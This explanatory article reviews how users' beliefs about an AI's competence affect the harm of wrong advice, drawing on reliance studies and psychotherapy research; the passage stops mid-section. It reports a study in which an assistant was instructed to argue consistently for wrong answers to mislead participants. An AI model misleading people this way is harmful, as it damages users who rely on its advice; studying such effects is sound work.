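# How users' beliefs about an AI's competence change the harm its advice can do

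## How can a user's belief change the harm done by the same advice?

People ask AI systems for advice about their health, money, work and relationships, and some of the answers are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that an unreliable system does harm through the people who accept its conclusions. The harm may therefore depend on what users believe about the system as well as on what it gets wrong. Psychotherapy researchers have long studied a related effect, in which patients' expectations and their bond with the therapist predict how treatment turns out. With AI, a belief that helps good advice work may also make bad advice more harmful.

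The same wrong advice can endanger one user and not another, depending on how competent each believes the AI to be. Suppose two people who take the blood thinner warfarin ask the same chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache, and it tells both that the combination is fine. This is wrong, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. One person thinks of the chatbot as a kind of pharmacist and takes the ibuprofen. The other treats its answer as a quick first look, calls a real pharmacist and doesn't take the ibuprofen.

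The two differ in perceived competence, which is how able a user believes an adviser to be, regardless of its real accuracy. Perceived competence often does not lead directly to action, and the research vocabulary exists largely to distinguish the steps from belief to action.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on an adviser, while reliance is the actual use of the advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022; XAI means explainable AI) takes its definition of trust from the automation researchers Lee and See, who called it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. They measure reliance by watching what people decide or do, because behaviour can be recorded directly and questionnaires measure it poorly.

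The simplest measure of reliance is the follow rate, the share of advice that users act on or adopt. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, use the usual terms "overreliance" for accepting an AI's incorrect answers and "underreliance" for rejecting its correct ones. Discrimination is the follow rate for right advice minus the follow rate for wrong advice. It is zero for a person who follows all advice and for a person who follows none.

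Trust scores predict reliance only loosely. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated trust in the AI and their tendency to agree with it, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even that figure is doubtful, because the correlations reported for the separate experimental conditions were negative. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said their instructors knew more than AI, but they asked AI more often because it was socially easier.

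In a study by Jones and colleagues, low trust in an assistant did little to protect people from its bad advice. Some of the participants discussed four questions with an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer, and they learned after each conversation that it had been wrong. Asked at the end how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had switched to its answer on the fifth question. The assistant's influence was somewhat smaller than that figure suggests, because the researchers had picked a question each person was unsure about and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

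Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) warn against using other self-reports, such as satisfaction or confidence, as a stand-in for appropriate reliance. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, they describe a shopping experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a chatbot-style tool more even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A design change that lowers trust scores may therefore leave the harm unchanged.

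### A simple model of the harm

The expected harm from a system's advice is a product of four quantities:

expected harm = number of answers × share that are harmful × follow rate for harmful answers × average loss

The loss includes only harm beyond what the user would have suffered without the AI. If the warfarin patient was going to take ibuprofen anyway, the chatbot's reply added no harm.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of belief in this model. A system gives 1,000 answers, 50 harmful and 950 good. Users at first follow 40% of both kinds. Something then persuades them that the system is expert, and they follow 80% of both kinds, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

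| Invented example | Follow rate 40% | Follow rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers acted on (of 50) | 20 | 40 |
| Good answers acted on (of 950) | 380 | 760 |
| Good answers rejected | 570 | 190 |
| Good answers acted on for each harmful one | 19 | 19 |

Harm and benefit have both doubled, so whether users are better off depends on the stakes. If each good answer brings a gain *g* and each harmful one a loss *L*, the net result is the follow rate multiplied by (950*g* − 50*L*). Belief changes only the follow rate, so it can change the size of a net gain or loss but can't turn one into the other. The result is a net loss when *L* is more than 19 times *g*. That is unlikely for restaurant tips but easy to imagine for drug interactions, where the same rise in confidence would double the net loss.

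The ratio of 19 to 1 changes only if users follow good and harmful answers at different rates. If they followed 80% of the good answers and 40% of the harmful ones, a discrimination of 40 percentage points, they would act on 760 good answers and 20 harmful ones, or 38 to 1.

Real people discriminate somewhat between right and wrong advice, though less than that. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, a discrimination of 14 percentage points.

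Berger and colleagues analyse these figures with signal detection theory, which separates a person's readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Their framework also shows where the invented example is too simple. If people had the ability those averages imply but were neutral instead of reluctant, they would follow about 58% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice. (This is a calculation from their averages, not a result they report.) Acceptance of right advice would rise by a factor of 1.7, while acceptance of wrong advice would more than double. This happens because a reluctant person takes only the most convincing advice, and as they become readier to accept advice, they also take advice that seemed less convincing. So where users already filter advice a little, more belief in the AI's competence can increase the ratio of harm to benefit.

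That is not a reason to make everyone sceptical. The AI was right in 77% of the cases in those datasets, and Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on it too little overall. But they counted correct and incorrect decisions, and an average of those counts doesn't show where one error does far more harm than one correct decision does good.

Besides the follow rate, a user's belief that an AI is expert may raise the other terms of the product, the number of answers and the average loss. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies of advice among people and found that decision makers prefer to consult expert advisers. Someone who thinks an AI is expert may therefore ask it more questions, and perhaps more serious ones.

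### Finding out what the user would have done

The model requires a comparison with what would have happened if the user had never seen the advice. Psychologists have a standard way to make this comparison, the judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice and may then revise the answer. If someone guesses that two cities are 300 kilometres apart, hears 600 from an adviser and settles on 400, the advice has moved the guess a third of the way. Kämmer and colleagues report that this is the typical result for numerical estimates, which means people give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. They also report that participants gave more weight to estimates they had to pay for, probably because they took the price as a sign of quality.

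Researchers applied the method to AI with little change. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that such studies surged around 2020 and typically used systems that output a single label, such as "genuine" or "fake". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants answered before seeing the advice.

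Even with a first answer in hand, researchers disagree about what to count. Take a participant who answers wrongly, sees the AI give the same wrong answer and stays put. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which ten of the 22 studies used, that is overreliance, although the AI may have changed nothing. Ten others set aside the cases where person and AI agreed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same restriction into a formal definition:

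reliance level = Pr(final choice = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

A measure that drops every case of agreement is closer to what the harm model needs, but it can miss the influence an AI has when it agrees with the user. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier work that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less closely. A person with a bad plan who hears the AI endorse it may stop looking for reasons against it, and the measure will record no influence.

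Guo and colleagues split the score that people lose into two parts. They compare three scores: the best anyone could reach by choosing well between their own answers and the AI's, the best possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participant did, and the participant's actual score. The gap between the first and second is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between the second and third is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. A mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy can cause the first kind of loss, and telling people the accuracy might fix it. This would help much less with the second kind, when someone knows that one answer in twenty is bad but cannot tell which.

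Judge-advisor experiments that make people give an estimate before seeing advice probably understate how much a chatbot's advice would influence them. Many people ask a chatbot a question because they don't have an answer yet, and in several of the experiments that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, people who had not first made their own estimate ended up closer to the adviser's.

### Source credibility, and three beliefs that studies mix

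The same words can persuade more when they come from a source the reader trusts. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed topics and varied only the source named at the end. For example, they attributed an article on atomic submarines either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. Across the four topics, articles attributed to high-credibility sources produced a net shift of opinion towards their position in 23.0% of cases, against 6.6% for the same articles attributed to low-credibility sources. The source affected whether students accepted an article's conclusion, but not how well they learned its facts.

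The main analysis covered only 61 students, and the effect of trusting the source varied by topic. It was very large for submarines, with a net shift in opinion of 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, but slightly reversed for an article on the future of cinemas. Four weeks later, the overall net shifts for trusted and distrusted sources were about 12% and 14%, apparently because students no longer connected what they had read with the source they had doubted. If AI advice works the same way, a user's initial scepticism may fade while the advice still influences them. The experiment had no neutral source for comparison, so it could not show whether trusted sources gained influence or distrusted ones lost it, though Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation.

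It also left open what exactly the students believed. Most of them presumably doubted *Pravda*'s motives, not just its knowledge of submarines. "Credibility" covered at least two beliefs, that a source is competent and that it means well. Studies of AI often add a third, that the source has authority, so that its word counts whether or not it is right. An experiment that introduces a chatbot as a hospital's official medical assistant strengthens all three beliefs at once, so if people then follow the chatbot's advice more, nobody can tell which belief was responsible.

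There is good reason to think that beliefs about an adviser's competence work differently from beliefs about their good will. Kämmer and colleagues describe a study in which people said they would choose advisers mainly for competence, but then favoured those who had expressed positive feelings towards them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that shared values build trust beyond the effect of perceived competence. The two beliefs also affect each other. When human advisers disclose a conflict of interest, people ought to believe less in their good will, but some read the disclosure as a sign of expertise and follow the biased advice more.

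Users may find it especially hard to tell whether an AI lacks ability or good will. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues could tell that the always-wrong assistant was usually wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The researchers had instructed it to mislead. The difference matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes is still worth consulting on the subjects it knows, while those are the subjects on which an adviser working against the user can do the most harm.

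Standing is different because it can give a person grounds to act without any view of the system's ability. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about fares may rely on the answer simply because they assume the chatbot speaks for the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a passenger correctly made that assumption but was misled about the fare rules. The airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the misleading information, even though the correct version was elsewhere on its website.

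## What does psychotherapy research show about expectation and the bond with the therapist?

Psychotherapy researchers also distinguish between people's beliefs about a helper, and have spent decades comparing those beliefs with patients' outcomes. Much of this work concerns expectancy, treatment credibility and the therapeutic alliance. Expectancy is a patient's belief, before or early in treatment, about how much it will help. Treatment credibility is how sensible and convincing the treatment seems to the patient. The therapeutic alliance is the bond between patient and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks.

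Someone with a fear of flying may find a therapist's explanation of exposure treatment logical and still expect to fail at it. Constantino, Ametrano and Greenberg (2012) point out in *Clinician Interventions and Participant Characteristics That Foster Adaptive Patient Expectations for Psychotherapy* that people can also have expectations of therapy before they meet a therapist, but can judge its credibility only once they know something about the treatment.

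### What the questionnaires ask

The most widely used measure of expectancy, the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire, has six items, three on credibility and three on expectancy. Patients answer four of the items on a scale from 1 to 9 and the other two as a percentage. For credibility, for example, they rate how logical the treatment seems. In *Patients' Outcome Expectations Matter in Psychological Interventions for Patients with Diabetes*, Snippe, Schroevers and colleagues (2015) asked 91 patients with diabetes and depressive symptoms two questions about expectancy. They asked how likely the treatment was to help and how patients expected to feel at the end of it. Answers to the second question ranged from "worse" to "completely recovered".

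Wilhelm, Basedow and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct positive and negative dimensions of psychotherapy treatment expectations*, asked 404 current, future and former patients how much they expected to improve and how much they expected to get worse. The two answers were largely unrelated, so a low score on a scale of expected improvement does not mean that a patient expects to get worse. The distinction matters for nocebo effects, in which people get worse because they expect to.

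Alliance questionnaires cover the relationship and the shared work. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) gives sample items, including "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on". The studies it reviewed used 39 different measures. Even the best-established ones share less than half their variance, so "alliance" does not mean quite the same thing in every study.

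A strong alliance also differs from deference to an expert. In a session that Flückiger and colleagues reproduce, a client calls the therapist the expert and asks to be shown the best way to get over their worries. The therapist thanks the client for this trust but says they both need a shared understanding of the problem and of how to proceed.

Of these measures, expectancy is probably the closest to perceived competence, but it also depends on what patients think of the treatment and of their own chances of changing.

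### Jerome Frank and the common factors

*The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) traces the interest in such beliefs to Saul Rosenzweig, who observed in 1936 that therapies with very different theories had similar results. He suggested they worked through whatever they had in common. Jerome Frank developed the idea in *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), which described four common elements: a working relationship, a rationale that makes the treatment credible, a set of procedures or rituals, and a healing setting. Frank thought patients arrive demoralised and therapy helps by restoring their hope. If he was right, a plausible explanation from a trusted helper could do good even when the theory behind it is wrong.

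The best-developed modern version is Bruce Wampold's contextual model. In this model, patient and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in several ways. The patient gains a connection with a caring person, and an explanation of the problem gives them hope. The therapy's techniques add to that hope and get the patient to do healthy things, such as seeing friends or questioning gloomy thoughts. In Wampold's model, techniques help in these ways rather than by repairing a specific defect.

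Rosenzweig's observation has held up only in part. Cuijpers and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found no significant difference between cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and supportive therapy for depression (0.10 standard deviations), and another in which CBT beat psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety by 0.56 standard deviations. Even equal results would not show that two treatments work in the same way. Cuijpers and colleagues also reject a popular 1992 pie chart that attributes 30% of patients' improvement to common factors, 15% to expectation or placebo effects and 15% to specific techniques, because its numbers were impressions from the literature and were not calculated from data.

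### How well the measures predict improvement

In 2018 the psychologist Michael Constantino and his colleagues published one meta-analysis of patients' expectations and another of treatment credibility. Patients improved more if they had higher early expectations, and also if they found the treatment more credible, as Coyne, Constantino and Muir (2019) report in *Therapist Responsivity to Patients' Early Treatment Beliefs and Psychotherapy Process*. Schaeuffele, Haering and colleagues (2026) still consider the expectations analysis the most comprehensive in *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes*. The credibility analysis was much smaller, with 24 samples, according to *Promoting Treatment Credibility* (Iles, Vîslă and colleagues, 2019). Flückiger and colleagues had by far the most data on the alliance between patient and therapist.

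| Measure | Samples | Patients | Correlation with outcome | Variance explained | Share improving, higher-scoring half v. lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectancy | 81 | 12,722 | 0.18 | 3.2% | 59% v. 41% |
| Credibility | 24 | 1,504 | 0.12 | 1.4% | 56% v. 44% |
| Alliance, face to face | 295 | about 30,000 | 0.278 | 7.7% | 64% v. 36% |
| Alliance, internet or phone | 23 | 1,178 | 0.275 | 7.6% | 64% v. 36% |

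The last two columns are calculated from the correlations. The first is the correlation squared, which is the share of the variation in outcomes associated with the measure. The second shows what the improvement rates would be for the half of patients who scored higher on the measure and the half who scored lower, if half of all patients improved.

Each of these measures leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation unexplained, so none is much use for predicting how a particular patient will do. A gap between 64% and 36% would still matter a great deal if a better alliance caused it. The comparison may also favor the alliance, because researchers usually measure expectancy at the very start, while patients rate the alliance during treatment, when they have had more time to notice whether the treatment is helping.

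Results are less consistent on whether expectancy predicts who fails to benefit. *A Scoping Review of Amenable Patient-Specific Predictors of Treatment Failure* lists six studies in which expectancy did not predict treatment failure and others in which patients with lower expectations were more likely to drop out.

Distance seems to make little difference to how strongly the alliance and expectancy are related to outcomes. Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same correlation for the alliance in internet-based therapy as in face-to-face therapy, although researchers had often suggested that it would matter less online. For expectancy, Schaeuffele and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of individual patients' data that found a standardised coefficient of 0.27, with no significant difference between digital and face-to-face treatment. However, therapy by phone or video still has a human therapist,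 so the alliance result doesn't show what happens when the helper is a machine.

### Do these beliefs cause improvement?

Expectation and alliance could correlate with outcome without affecting it, though writers on therapy sometimes say that they "drive" it. A patient who sleeps better after two sessions has good reason to expect more progress and to think well of the therapist. Visla, Constantino and Flückiger found in *Predictors of Change in Patient Treatment Outcome Expectation* (2021) that expectations rise on average during CBT for generalised anxiety disorder. Early improvement also strongly predicts the final result, with a correlation of about 0.40 in one meta-analysis, so it could by itself produce a link between alliance and outcome.

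In their 2018 meta-analysis, Flückiger and colleagues tested this explanation with 66 studies that reported the alliance correlation both before and after adjusting for patients' initial characteristics and early changes in therapy. The correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22, and the difference was not statistically significant. Early improvement is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though the adjustment could remove only the influences that researchers had measured.

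Snippe and colleagues had patients rate their expectations after the first session. The ratings predicted depressive symptoms at the end of treatment, but not after the second or fourth session. This is some evidence that high expectations did not merely reflect a quick recovery already under way. If they had, patients with high ratings should have had fewer symptoms soon afterwards. The delay also counts against Frank's idea that hope brings rapid relief, though with 91 patients the study could easily have missed a small early effect.

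**Differences between patients and changes within one patient.** Most studies test whether patients with a good alliance do better than patients with a poor one, but part of any difference may come from the patients themselves. Someone who gets on easily with others may both like the therapist and have friends who help them recover. A within-patient analysis instead compares each patient with their own average, to test whether they have fewer symptoms than usual in the week after a session in which they rated the alliance higher than usual. Lasting traits, such as getting on easily with others, can't explain such a pattern because they don't change from week to week.

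Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this for 5,350 patients in 17 datasets, covering the first seven sessions. Patients typically rated the alliance at the end of a session and their symptoms at the start of the next, so it was clear which came first. A better alliance than usual predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, and fewer symptoms than usual predicted a better alliance. Flückiger and colleagues describe this as often an upward spiral. The objection about early improvement is therefore correct, but it accounts for only one direction of the relationship.

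Zilcha-Mano, Roose and colleagues (2019), in *Not Just Nonspecific Factors*, similarly distinguish a patient's general tendency to form good relationships from changes in the alliance during treatment. They argue that the tendency makes therapy possible, while the changes are an active ingredient. As evidence, they report that changes in the alliance predict improvement more strongly in therapies that work directly on the relationship than in CBT, and that they matter more for patients on a placebo than for those on an antidepressant.

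Patients' expectations may affect outcomes through the alliance, since a hopeful patient may be easier to work with. Constantino and colleagues describe a study of group therapy for grief in which patients with higher early expectations formed better alliances, and those with better alliances had better outcomes. Studies of depressed patients found the same pattern. The alliance can also affect expectations. In CBT for generalised anxiety, patients' expectations fell after a rupture in the alliance, especially if they had been low to begin with.

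Expectation might instead work by getting patients to do what the therapist recommends. Homework completion is the closest measure in this research to the follow rate in studies of advice, and the evidence on it is mixed. In a study of CBT for anxiety that Constantino and colleagues cite, patients with higher expectations did more of their homework, and doing more homework was associated with a larger early drop in anxiety. Snippe and colleagues found that expectations predicted homework completion in mindfulness-based therapy but not in CBT, and that homework did not explain why hopeful patients ended up less depressed. But hopeful patients were more likely to complete the treatment. Believing that a helper is good may therefore keep people coming back without making them follow each piece of advice.

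### The sceptical case and the reply

Cuijpers and colleagues think nobody has yet shown how psychotherapy works. Randomised trials can show that a therapy helps, but not which part of it is responsible. Before accepting that the alliance or any other factor causes recovery, they would want evidence that it changes before the symptoms do, that more of it brings more improvement, and that no third influence changes both. They also ask for supporting experiments and a strong theory. They conclude that no factor, including the common factors and the specific techniques of CBT, meets all these criteria.

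In their 2018 meta-analysis, Flückiger and colleagues call the alliance a "moderate causal facilitative factor", based on studies that follow patients over time. They concede that this is not experimental proof, which they consider out of reach because researchers can't ethically assign patients to a bad relationship. Cuijpers and colleagues answer that an experiment would be difficult but possible. Every patient could receive a decent relationship, with half of the therapists told to keep it steady and the other half told to keep strengthening it.

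The 2020 analysis of 17 datasets greatly strengthens the evidence that changes in the alliance come before changes in symptoms, but Cuijpers and colleagues had already accepted that they may. They still object that something unmeasured could cause both changes, and within-patient data only partly rule this out. For example, a new job or the end of a quarrel at home might make a patient warmer towards the therapist one day and less depressed the following week. The most reasonable reading is that the alliance probably has a modest effect of its own, of uncertain size, and that the correlation of 0.278 also reflects other influences.

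### Experiments that change the belief

The more direct test is to change what patients believe while keeping the treatment the same. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues describe a randomised trial of antidepressants that did this by giving patients either a 50% or a 100% chance of receiving the real drug rather than a placebo. Patients who were certain of getting the drug had higher expectations, and their symptoms fell further. Meta-analyses also found that response to medication was on average 15% higher among patients who knew they were taking it than among those who took it in placebo-controlled trials and could not be sure.

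This is stronger evidence of causation than the correlations above, but it comes from drug treatment. It also shares a problem that Cuijpers and colleagues raise about psychotherapy research. Mental health has no objective test, so researchers rely on questionnaires and interviews, and a patient who expects to feel better may describe the same week more cheerfully.

Other studies suggest how much a relationship with the clinician can add when the treatment itself is inert. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues cite an analysis of depressed patients taking only a placebo. Between the second and sixth weeks, those who saw a physician weekly improved by 4.24 points on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression. Those with one visit fewer improved by 3.33 points, and those with two fewer by 2.49. In patients on a real drug, extra visits had about half as much effect. Patients with more visits may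 have differed in other ways, but experiments with acupuncture support the same conclusion, because the placebo effect was larger with a warm, empathic practitioner than with a neutral one.

It is fairly easy to raise expectations without improving a treatment. In an experiment that Constantino and colleagues describe, volunteers standing in for patients expected more from a therapy when its description called it new and scientifically tested, included successful cases, or used jargon instead of plain words. Schaeuffele and colleagues cite a video experiment in which a therapist who came across as both warm and competent did most to turn negative expectations into positive ones, while either quality alone worked less well. Neither experiment measured whether people recovered.

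Attempts to raise expectations in psychotherapy itself have produced weaker evidence about recovery. In the 1960s, researchers gave some patients a preparatory interview that explained how therapy works and suggested that it would take effect within four months. Those patients attended more often and had better outcomes than patients without the interview. But the interview also taught them how to behave in therapy, so the promise of success may not have contributed to the improvement. A much later pilot trial, with only seven patients in each group, added techniques for raising expectations to cognitive therapy for depression. The patients who received them were less hopeless and less depressed early on, but this advantage disappeared by the end of treatment.

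A therapist's enthusiasm can also backfire. Constantino and colleagues report an experiment in which anxious participants with high expectations did well only if a warm, enthusiastic therapist explained the treatment, while those with low expectations did well only if the therapist was cooler. Coyne and colleagues describe what may be a similar case, a patient with social anxiety and panic disorder who said that earlier therapists had been so positive about his progress that he felt they didn't really understand him.

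### Do people form an alliance with a chatbot?

According to Schaeuffele and colleagues, users of digital mental health programmes form a bond and agree with the goals and tasks about as much as patients in conventional therapy do. A stronger score on this alliance is also associated with better outcomes, as it is in conventional therapy. But some programmes include a human guide, and the bond may be with that person, while the agreement on goals and tasks concerns the software. A link between the overall alliance score and recovery therefore doesn't show that a bond with a machine helps.

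The question matters more with general-purpose chatbots because there is often no human helper at all. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who used systems such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared transcripts of their chats and gave interviews. They came to trust the AI partly because its answers felt personal and familiar, and partly because they felt in control of the conversation. The AI's warm, persuasive wording seemed to encourage this trust and to make it harder for them to remember that they were talking to a machine trained to converse like a human.

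Users' trust in an AI may have little to do with its accuracy. Volpato and colleagues cite a study of people who used generative AI for social anxiety. People with more severe problems trusted it because they found it empathetic and non-judgemental, while those with milder symptoms held back because of its inaccuracies, poor long-term memory and weak grasp of their personal situation. If this pattern is general, the users who most need help may pay the least attention to whether the advice is right.

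It is still unclear whether a bond with a chatbot predicts recovery. Older, rule-based CBT chatbots improve symptoms even though users often complain that their replies are rigid and generic, so a strong bond may not be necessary. Volpato and colleagues recruited people who already turned to AI often, and the study did not track symptoms, so it can't show whether the people who trusted AI most were any better off.

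## Can a trusted helper do more harm?

Most research on expectancy and the alliance concerns treatments that aim to help, and it links both to modestly better outcomes. To conclude that a trusted helper can also do more harm takes an inference with two premises:

1. Amplification: belief in a helper increases the effect of what the helper says.
2. Symmetry: the increase is the same whether what the helper says is good or bad.

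Belief in a helper may increase the effect of bad statements as well as good ones. The correlations between patients' beliefs and their outcomes can only help show whether belief increases a helper's effect in general, because the underlying studies did not compare good therapy with bad.

Trust in a helper would add the same weight to good and bad statements if people couldn't tell them apart. People go to a helper because they can't judge the matter well themselves, but they can often tell the difference to some extent. A helper's manner may both soften a bad message and make it more convincing.

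A statement can have two kinds of effect. It can change how someone feels, or even how their body reacts, because of what it leads them to expect. It can also lead them to do something, such as take a drug. Experiments on the harm from clinicians' words mostly study the effects of expectation, while wrong advice from an AI does most of its harm by leading people to act on it.

### Harm from expectation alone

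*What Do Placebo and Nocebo Effects Have to Do With Health Equity?* describes an experiment in which volunteers rated their pain during an infusion of remifentanil, a powerful painkiller. They felt less pain when they thought they were receiving the drug, even if the infusion hadn't started. They felt more pain when the researchers told them it had stopped, even if it was still running. What they heard also affected activity in brain regions that process pain, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

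The inference that trust can add to the harm assumes that words can do harm, through nocebo effects like this one or in some other way. But the experiment did not vary how much the volunteers trusted the researchers, so it doesn't test whether trust increases the harm.

Some evidence suggests that hopeful messages have stronger effects than gloomy ones, which would count against symmetry. *Minimizing nocebo effects by conditioning with verbal suggestion* reports a trial in which healthy volunteers first learned to expect more itch. The researchers then taught one group to expect less itch, gave a second group more negative suggestions, and stopped reinforcing the earlier learning in a third. All the volunteers later received histamine, which makes skin itch. The group taught to expect less itch gave an average rating of 5.7, which was 0.8 points below the third group's 6.5. The group given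 more negative suggestions averaged 6.8, only 0.3 points above the third group. However, the third group was not a neutral baseline, because its members had also learned to expect more itch.

Results from research on patients are mixed. Wilhelm and colleagues cite a long-term study in which a lack of positive expectations predicted depressive symptoms and suicidality more than negative expectations did. But Schaeuffele and colleagues describe a trial of psychological treatments for pain in which patients who expected no change or a worsening had bad outcomes more often. The researchers had not assigned these expectations, so some of these patients may have expected little because their pain was harder to treat.

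### A clinician's manner and a skin reaction

*Harnessing the Placebo Effect* (Howe, Goyer and Crum, 2017) reports the closest test of the two premises. The study varied both a clinician's manner and whether she predicted benefit or harm. The researchers gave 164 healthy volunteers a skin prick with histamine, which raises a small itchy bump called a wheal. A research assistant playing the clinician then applied a cream with no active ingredient, telling some volunteers that it would reduce the reaction and others that it would increase it.

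*When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019) describes how the provider varied how warm and competent she seemed. To seem warm, she introduced herself, used the volunteer's name and sat closer. To seem competent, she spoke confidently, made no mistakes, kept the room tidy and wore an "MD" name tag. To seem less competent, she put a blood pressure cuff on upside down and wore a student doctor's tag. The assistant who measured the wheals did not know which version each volunteer had seen.

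| Clinician's manner | "The cream will reduce the reaction" | "The cream will increase the reaction" |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Strongest placebo effect; the wheal shrank more than with the negative message | No evidence of a stronger nocebo effect |
| Warm, less competent | Intermediate placebo effect | No evidence of a stronger nocebo effect |
| Competent, less warm | Intermediate placebo effect, indistinguishable from the row above | No evidence of a stronger nocebo effect |
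| Cold and less competent | No placebo effect; the wheal kept growing | The wheal grew at the same rate as with the positive message |

These results support amplification when the message is hopeful. The gap between the two messages seems to have widened because reassurance worked better when the clinician was warm and competent. Jarrett (2017) reports in *The placebo effect is amplified when doctors appear likeable and competent* that the researchers had expected the clinician's manner to strengthen the nocebo effect as well, but found no evidence that it did. The published summary describes the impact of expectations in general as "enhanced", which could easily be mistaken for support for symmetry.

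This doesn't refute symmetry. The experiment split 164 people across eight combinations, with only about 20 in each, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The volunteers were also healthy and had little to fear from a cream. *Placebo and the law of identification* (Bierman, Weil and Dahmer, 2024) cites work suggesting that people are especially receptive to negative suggestions when they face surgery or severe illness.

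The clinician's warmth may also have weakened her warning. *A Qualitative Systematic Review of Effects of Provider Characteristics and Nonverbal Behavior* describes experiments in which women with menstrual pain were less anxious and expected the pain to pass sooner when a clinician was warm, and were more anxious when the clinician was cold. If a friendly manner calms people, it could add to the benefit of a hopeful message and reduce the harm of a frightening one. Even a clear nocebo result would not have shown which belief caused it, because the "MD" name tag signalled rank as well as ability.

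Howe and colleagues describe another trial, in which 117 patients with chronic back pain received either real or sham electrical stimulation. In both groups, patients did better when the therapist listened actively, showed sympathy and asked about their lives. But these therapists also spent about 30 minutes with each patient instead of five. And because the sham treatment was harmless, the trial does not show whether a good interaction would also increase the harm from a bad treatment.

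### False memories in therapy

In some cases, what a therapist said to a patient was itself harmful. *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories* (Otgaar, Curci and colleagues, 2022) analyses excerpts from the treatment of a girl in Italy who at first had no memory of abuse. Over many sessions, her therapist asked questions implying that her father had abused her. The therapist also used eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a trauma therapy that uses techniques researchers have linked to changes in memory. The girl gradually began to remember abuse and named her father as the abuser. A court ruled that the therapist had implanted the memories.

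*The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* reviews research on people who recovered such memories and later withdrew their claims. Many said their therapists had suggested they had been abused and had repressed the memory. For some, therapy also helped create a story that explained why they were unwell. Jerome Frank thought plausible explanations restore patients' hope, but in these cases such an explanation helped create a false memory of abuse. This is some of the best evidence for symmetry, because the kind of explanation that helps patients in ordinary therapy also made false content more convincing.

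The same cases are much weaker evidence that trust amplifies harm, because nobody compared patients who trusted their therapists a lot with those who trusted them little. Repeated suggestive questions might have changed the girl's memory even if she had no special faith in the therapist. People who withdrew their claims are also an unusual group, and they were explaining a belief they no longer held.

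Researchers disagree about how often therapy produces false memories. *Tilting at Windmills*, which defends the concept of repression against its critics, discusses a large survey in which 7% of people said they had seen a therapist who discussed the possibility of repressed abuse, and 5% said they had recovered memories of abuse in therapy that they had not had before. About 30% of those who recovered memories did so only outside sessions. The survey had no question about whether the therapist or the patient raised the subject, or whether they discussed it before the memory appeared. It also can't show how many of the memories were false.

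Therapists who make this mistake may be slow to notice it. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* cites a survey on memory recovery techniques in which a median of 5% of participants doubted that the recovered memories were authentic.

### When a poor alliance does the harm

In one study of psychosis, therapy seemed to do harm when the therapeutic alliance was poor. *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful* (Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed a randomised trial of 308 people in a first or second episode. All received routine care, and some also received either CBT or supportive counselling. Patients rated the alliance at the fourth session on a scale from 0 to 7. Eighteen months after the trial began, psychiatrists rated each patient's symptoms without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

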